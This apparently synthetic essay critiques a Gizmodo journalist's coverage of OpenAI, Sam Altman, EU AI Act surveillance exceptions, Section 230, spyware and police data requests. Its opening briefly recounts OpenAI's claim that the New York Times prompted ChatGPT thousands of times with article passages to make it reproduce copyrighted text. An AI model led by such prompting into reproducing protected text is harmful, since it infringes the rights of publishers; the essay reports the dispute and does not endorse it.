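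Ropek was right that the accusation strained the meaning of hacking. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) noted that OpenAI did not accuse the Times of breaking any anti-hacking law. But Ropek's subheading also called the accusations "vague," and parts of them were precise. OpenAI alleged that the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had fed the chatbot passages from the articles it wanted reproduced. Ropek did not test either claim. In March the Times told the court that the first few words or sentences of an article could be enough, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024). So the Times had used its own text in the prompts, and the two sides disagreed about how much text it took and whether that excused the copying.

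His articles of August 2025 are less precise. In Gizmodo's *As Fears About AI Grow, Sam Altman Says Gen-Z Are the ‘Luckiest’*, he reported that Altman had called current graduates "the luckiest kids in all of history" and thought they should be grateful. Altman had actually said on a podcast that if he were graduating now, "I would feel like the luckiest kid in all of history." Lichtenberg (2025), in *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the ‘luckiest’ kids in history*, reported that Altman also conceded that "some classes of jobs will totally go away." Ropek drew on Fortune's coverage but left out this concession, which made Altman sound more oblivious than he was.

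Ropek countered Altman's optimism with figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which put unemployment among recent graduates at 6.1 percent in computer science and 7.5 percent in computer engineering, compared with 3 percent in biology and art history. The figures are a fair objection to telling young programmers how lucky they are, though they don't establish that AI caused the higher unemployment.

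The article is much weaker on the technology. Ropek dismissed Altman's remarks as mostly "PR fluff" and called AI a language prediction algorithm "on par with auto-correct." He answered the claim that a child born today will never be smarter than AI by saying that AI isn't conscious, which is a different matter. He then wrote that AI was good at replacing entry-level staff at technology companies, which conflicts with his comparison to auto-correct.

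That same week his archive at Gizmodo gained the playful subheading "Altman threw down the gauntlet, and made a little wager." It probably refers to Altman's quarrel with Musk on X, Musk's social network. Entrepreneur's *‘Will You Sign an Affidavit?’* also covered the quarrel. Altman dared Musk to swear that he had never had X's algorithm changed to hurt competitors or help his own companies, and offered to apologise if Musk did.

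Days later, Ropek summed up Altman's attitude as "Onward and upward!" in Gizmodo's *As People Ridicule GPT-5, Sam Altman Says OpenAI Will Need ‘Trillions’*. The article drew on The Verge's account of a dinner at which Altman told reporters that OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things" in releasing its new model, GPT-5, that investors were overexcited about AI, and that the company would spend trillions of dollars on data centres. Ropek asked whether chatbots were worth such sums, whether the money would do more good in schools, and whether people couldn't "just stick to search engines." He wondered if anybody had ever asked, though Goldman Sachs had published a report in 2024 on whether the spending would bring too little benefit. Still, the question deserved an answer from Altman, who had announced the spending and said investors were overexcited on the same evening.

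Ropek was less fair to GPT-5 itself. He led with users who found it dumb and boring, whereas Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, by a journalist who attended the dinner, called it "clearly superior" to OpenAI's earlier models at coding and creative writing. Many of the complaints were also about losing an older model. Altman said users had told him, "You took away my friend," according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025). In his article on graduates, Ropek had instead said that coders needed the old model back.

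Altman also said at the dinner that OpenAI would be "a very profitable company" if it didn't have to pay for training new models. He added that it would always be training the next one, so the profit depended on leaving out a cost the company had no plans to stop paying. The claim called for the suspicion Ropek recommended, but he did not mention it in the article, though he did call AI a "money pit."

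## His argument that AI safety should start with police surveillance

Ropek distrusted governments as well as companies. In his weekly column in mid-December 2023, titled *It Sure Looks Like Governments Want to Let AI Surveillance Run Wild*, he argued that politicians who publicly worried about AI were neglecting the uses most likely to hurt people, above all police surveillance.

### The December 2023 column

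The column was about the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Negotiators for the European Parliament, the European Commission and the Council, which represents national governments, had reached a provisional agreement on 8 December. Ropek gave them credit for banning social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. His complaint was about live facial recognition, software that compares faces on camera with a watchlist as people pass. EU law calls it real-time remote biometric identification.

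The deal barred police from using this software in public places, with exceptions. Ropek named two: preventing "a specific and present terrorist threat," and identifying or finding someone suspected of a crime. He also quoted Parliament's assurance that police would need a judge's approval first and could use the technology only for listed crimes. He left out a third exception, the hardest to object to, for finding victims of abduction, trafficking and sexual exploitation.

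Damini Satija, who headed Amnesty International's Algorithmic Accountability Lab, told Ropek that there was much to celebrate in the law but that it did not go far enough. She said national security exemptions were "often just a way for governments to implement quite expansive surveillance systems." She also objected that European companies could still export systems that the Act banned at home. Amnesty had criticised sales of European surveillance products to China, which used them on Uyghurs, and to Israel, which used them on Palestinians.

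Christoph Schmon, international policy director of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), wrote to Ropek that the exceptions made the new ban on face recognition in public and the restrictions on predictive policing (using software to forecast crime) "look like Swiss cheese." He added that much would depend on technical details and enforcement.

Both interviewees worked for organisations that campaign against facial recognition by governments, and Ropek quoted nobody who defended the exceptions. He concluded that leaders talked "ad nauseam" about AI's dangers while doing little about them. He asked why these uses weren't "a first priority for regulators" if people were serious about AI "safety." The quotation marks around "safety" fit his dismissal of extinction warnings later that month.

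### Whether lawmakers ignored surveillance

Ropek wrongly wrote that the law would bar systems it deems "high-risk", such as emotion recognition and social scoring. The Act does ban those two, but as prohibited practices. High-risk systems are legal if their makers and users meet certain duties, such as assessing the effect on fundamental rights. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the press release Ropek quoted, lists the two groups under separate headings. Several police uses of AI are classed as high-risk, so his mistake made the Act look tougher on police than it was, which weakened his own case.

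He also missed a better example. Parliament had voted earlier in 2023 to ban emotion recognition in policing, migration, schools and workplaces, but national governments had policing and migration removed from the ban, according to Access Now's *Human rights protections…with exceptions*. Ropek counted the remaining ban as a success and did not mention that it did not cover police.

His claim that lawmakers had "chosen to ignore" the most dangerous forms of AI contradicts the restrictions he had just described. Police use of facial recognition was one of the largest obstacles in the negotiations, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an 'attack on civil rights'*. The prohibitions were the first of the Act's substantive rules to apply, in February 2025, as KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024) set out. The rules for general-purpose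 models, such as those behind ChatGPT, came later, so in that sense regulators did make surveillance a first priority.

The accusation in his headline, that governments *wanted* this surveillance, has held up much better. Investigate Europe (2025) analysed more than 100 documents from closed meetings of EU ambassadors, which show that governments paid close attention to surveillance because they wanted to keep using it. In November 2022 the French representative said that the exclusion of security and defence from the law "must be maintained at all costs." A year later, France and six other countries pushed for a longer list of crimes that would justify live facial recognition, and Greece wanted prisons and border zones left out of any ban.

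### The case for narrow exceptions

Thierry Breton, the European commissioner involved, called the result "a full ban…with only three exceptions," as Access Now reported. Carme Artigas, who spoke for the Spanish presidency of the Council, said the text had "no loopholes" that would undermine fundamental rights. Dragos Tudorache, one of the two members of Parliament who led the work on the bill, said it protected citizens against "any abuses of technology by public authorities."

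The practical argument behind these assurances is that police have little time when someone has abducted a child or is about to attack a crowd, and software may pick out a face that officers would miss. Limiting each search to a set time, place and purpose, with a judge's approval, should keep them rare.

Amnesty International replied in *EU*, a statement on the deal, that no safeguards could prevent the harm. It cited its research in New York, Hyderabad and the Occupied Palestinian Territories. None of those places had the AI Act's rules, so the research is better evidence of what police do with facial recognition than of whether these safeguards would fail.

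But even if every officer obeys the rules, the software has to scan everyone who walks past to find one suspect. A judge can limit when and where the cameras do this, but cannot exempt passers-by from it. Restricting the software to fewer crimes will not satisfy anyone who thinks the scanning itself is the harm.

Satija's remark about national security raises a bigger problem than the police exceptions, but Ropek blurred the difference by discussing them together. The police exceptions require a judge's approval and are limited by a list of crimes, while the national security exemption removes an activity from the Act entirely, even when a private company carries it out. Investigate Europe warned that police could use the exemption to monitor climate protests.

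Lawyers and academics disagreed about how far governments could take this. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Investigate Europe that the EU's highest court reads national security exceptions narrowly and makes governments justify them. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer and a critic of government algorithms, expected the exemptions to change little, because national constitutions still protect people. But Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel said that oversight usually starts after the violation, and that the people affected are often in no position to complain. Her objection is more practical, since people can hardly challenge surveillance they don't know about.

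### Regulating surveillance and advanced models together

By asking why surveillance didn't come first, Ropek implied that regulators had to choose, but the December deal covered both surveillance and the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers of those models would have to test them, reduce any "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, also covered both parts of the deal. Its newsletter *AISN #29* described the bans on social scoring and some predictive policing, as well as the fight over rules for advanced models.

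There is also a technical reason to handle them together. Sarah Hamid of the EFF, quoted by The Living Library, a site about technology and government, said that advanced models let governments turn scattered data into "a single intelligence engine." Police once needed a warrant or a specific lead to search across several datasets. Now an officer could ask a model, in plain English, to find everyone who attended a protest and show where else they appear on the city's cameras. A law about cameras would not cover the model, and a safety test for whether models follow instructions would not flag this use, because the model is doing what the police ask.

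Developers also have some say in how AI is used for surveillance. According to nralston's *Always Watching*, Anthropic refused to lift its restriction on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk." Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026) called for AI regulation, stronger privacy law, bans on facial recognition and the break-up of "state/tech cartels."

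Ropek described surveillance as the AI "most likely to spin out of control," but police can abuse a system that works perfectly. The remedies for such abuse are mostly warrants, audits and courts, whereas people who fear losing control of AI want tests and limits on the models themselves. One clear advantage of Ropek's priority is that police already have AI surveillance tools, so regulators can respond to known abuses without forecasting. That is a good reason to act early on surveillance, but not to delay rules for models.

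### The AI Act since 2023

Common Dreams' *Landmark Artificial Intelligence Act in EU Slammed as Rights 'Failure'* reported that Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. It entered into force that August. The exceptions in the final text are in some ways broader than those in the summary Ropek had read. According to the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, police may use live facial recognition against a "genuine and foreseeable" threat of terrorism as well as a present one, and against imminent threats to life or physical safety. They may also use it to search for missing persons. They may use it to look for a suspect only if the offence is on the Act's list and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. Investigate Europe counted 16 listed crimes, including the rather vague "environmental crime."

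Schmon was right that the details would matter. Biometric Update reported that Svenja Hahn, a German member of Parliament, objected to the text drafted two weeks after the deal. She said it let police run facial recognition on recorded footage without a court's approval, which negotiators had not agreed to.

Outsiders will find it hard to check what police do with their AI systems. Public bodies must list their high-risk systems in an EU database, but police, migration and border authorities list theirs in a section that only the Commission and national regulators can see, according to the text published by the Council of the EU. Public knowledge of police use is incomplete. Spain and the Netherlands were the only EU countries that had admitted to predictive policing when Investigate Europe published its findings. French officers have reportedly photographed people with police phones and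 identified them with facial recognition software, according to Biometric Update.

Regulators have been able to penalise breaches of the prohibitions since August 2025. About a year after the bans took effect, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under them. Organisations may have been complying, or regulators may have been slow. The second explanation is at least plausible because responsibility is split among many national authorities.

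In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Those bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The amendment also delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used by police, from August 2026 to December 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explained. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments.

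The distinction Ropek missed now affects when the rules apply. The original prohibitions are already in force, but police have until December 2027 to meet the duties attached to the tools they are allowed to use.

Satija's complaint about exports also still applies. In June 2026, EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, listed the continued export of prohibited systems in its *AI Omnibus analysis* as one of the problems lawmakers had not yet addressed. The charge of a double standard fits social scoring systems best, because the Act bans them in the EU. By contrast, the Act restricts police use of live facial recognition but lets companies sell the software even inside the EU, as Mondaq's *Prohibited AI Practices* pointed out.

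### The Section 230 bill

About a week before the surveillance column, Ropek wrote that Washington had decided to "let tech companies do whatever they want," whereas the EU was "actually trying to do AI governance." The comparison appeared in *Should Section 230 Protect AI Companies From Being Sued Out of Existence?*, a Gizmodo column about a Senate bill. Section 230 is the US law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. In the bill, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed denying companies that protection for claims involving generative AI.

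Ropek asked two experts whether the companies had the protection at all. Matt Perault of the University of North Carolina thought they often did not, because a service loses its immunity if it helps create the content even "in part." Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology said it would depend on the case. A chatbot that invents a false accusation has probably helped create it, but one that returns something like search results might still qualify. Ropek also cited the lawyer Jess Miers, who compared chatbots to search engines and autocomplete and argued that existing case law could protect them. His sources here are more balanced than those in the surveillance column.

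Perault doubted that the bill would settle the matter. He expected the courts to settle it first, since "Congress isn't currently capable of legislating." On 13 December Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Ted Cruz did, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023). The bill never got out of committee and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

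The American Civil Liberties Union and Schmon's employer, the EFF, joined industry groups in opposing the bill, warning that it would threaten free expression and content moderation, according to Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023). So one of the groups Ropek relied on to criticise government surveillance also opposed making AI companies easier to sue.

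In August 2025 he wrote again about Washington's leniency, in Gizmodo's *Trump Admin Has Dropped a Third of All Investigations Into Big Tech*. The advocacy group Public Citizen had counted 142 federal investigations and enforcement actions against technology companies at the start of Trump's second term, and found that agencies had since withdrawn or halted 47. It also tallied $1.2 billion in political spending by these companies and their executives and investors. Ropek included facts that complicate the conclusion that this money bought leniency. Nearly half of it came from Musk, many of whose cases were still unresolved, and the administration had dropped actions against 165 corporations of all kinds.

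### Spyware, phone data and chips

Ropek's American surveillance stories were mostly not about AI, but they show why he worried about exceptions. *Jeb Bush’s Company Discussed Selling Shady Spyware to Cops*, published in Gizmodo in the spring of 2023, summarised a Financial Times report about NSO Group, an Israeli company whose spyware governments have used against journalists and activists. The private equity firm of Jeb Bush, the former governor of Florida, had considered buying 5 percent of a company that sold NSO's products in the United States. Bush would have promoted the products to agencies such as the FBI and the CIA.

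The talks took place in 2020 and failed. Ropek wrongly suggested that NSO's backers pursued the deal "despite the ban," since the US government did not blacklist NSO until 2021. But he was right to take the sales effort seriously. In November 2025 NSO appointed a former Trump official, David Friedman, as executive chairman, and he too hoped to sell to law enforcement, according to Gizmodo's *Former Trump Official To Lead Israeli Spyware Maker Accused of Targeting Journalists*. John Scott-Railton, a researcher at Citizen Lab, which investigates spyware, warned of a "silent spyware epidemic" in the lab's *John Scott-Railton on New NSO Group Ownership* (2025).

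In early 2024 Ropek covered a less visible method in Gizmodo's *The FBI Is Using Push Notifications to Catch Sexual Predators*, based on Washington Post reporting. When someone installs an app and allows alerts, a company such as Apple stores an identifier called a push token. Investigators can ask the company which customer the token belongs to, which can identify the user of an otherwise anonymous app. The Post found at least 130 requests for such data, in cases across 14 states. Ropek acknowledged that many readers would welcome a new way to catch paedophiles and terrorists, but reported critics' fears that police might use it on activists or on women seeking abortions.

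Ropek left out the Justice Department's defence. A spokesman had told the Post that investigators obtained only "non-content" data and fully complied with the Constitution, according to *The FBI's new tactic*, the Bend Bulletin's reprint of the Post article. That defence doesn't address the critics' fear about which crimes a legislature might add later, which also applies to the AI Act's list.

His August 2025 Gizmodo article on AI chips, *U.S. Allegedly Super-Charged Its Efforts to Prevent China From Getting American Chips*, is the least convincing of these. He summarised a Reuters report that American authorities had hidden location trackers in shipments they suspected would end up illegally in China, and compared this to the National Security Agency's practice of putting surveillance tools inside routers. Unlike a compromised router, which can expose what people write, a tracker in a shipment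 reveals where the goods go. American investigators have used trackers like these for decades, and Reuters' sources said the ones in this case went only into selected shipments under investigation, according to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025).

The trackers show how far a government will go to enforce an export ban it cares about. Satija wanted the EU to ban exports of surveillance systems, though software is much harder to track across a border than a crate of servers.
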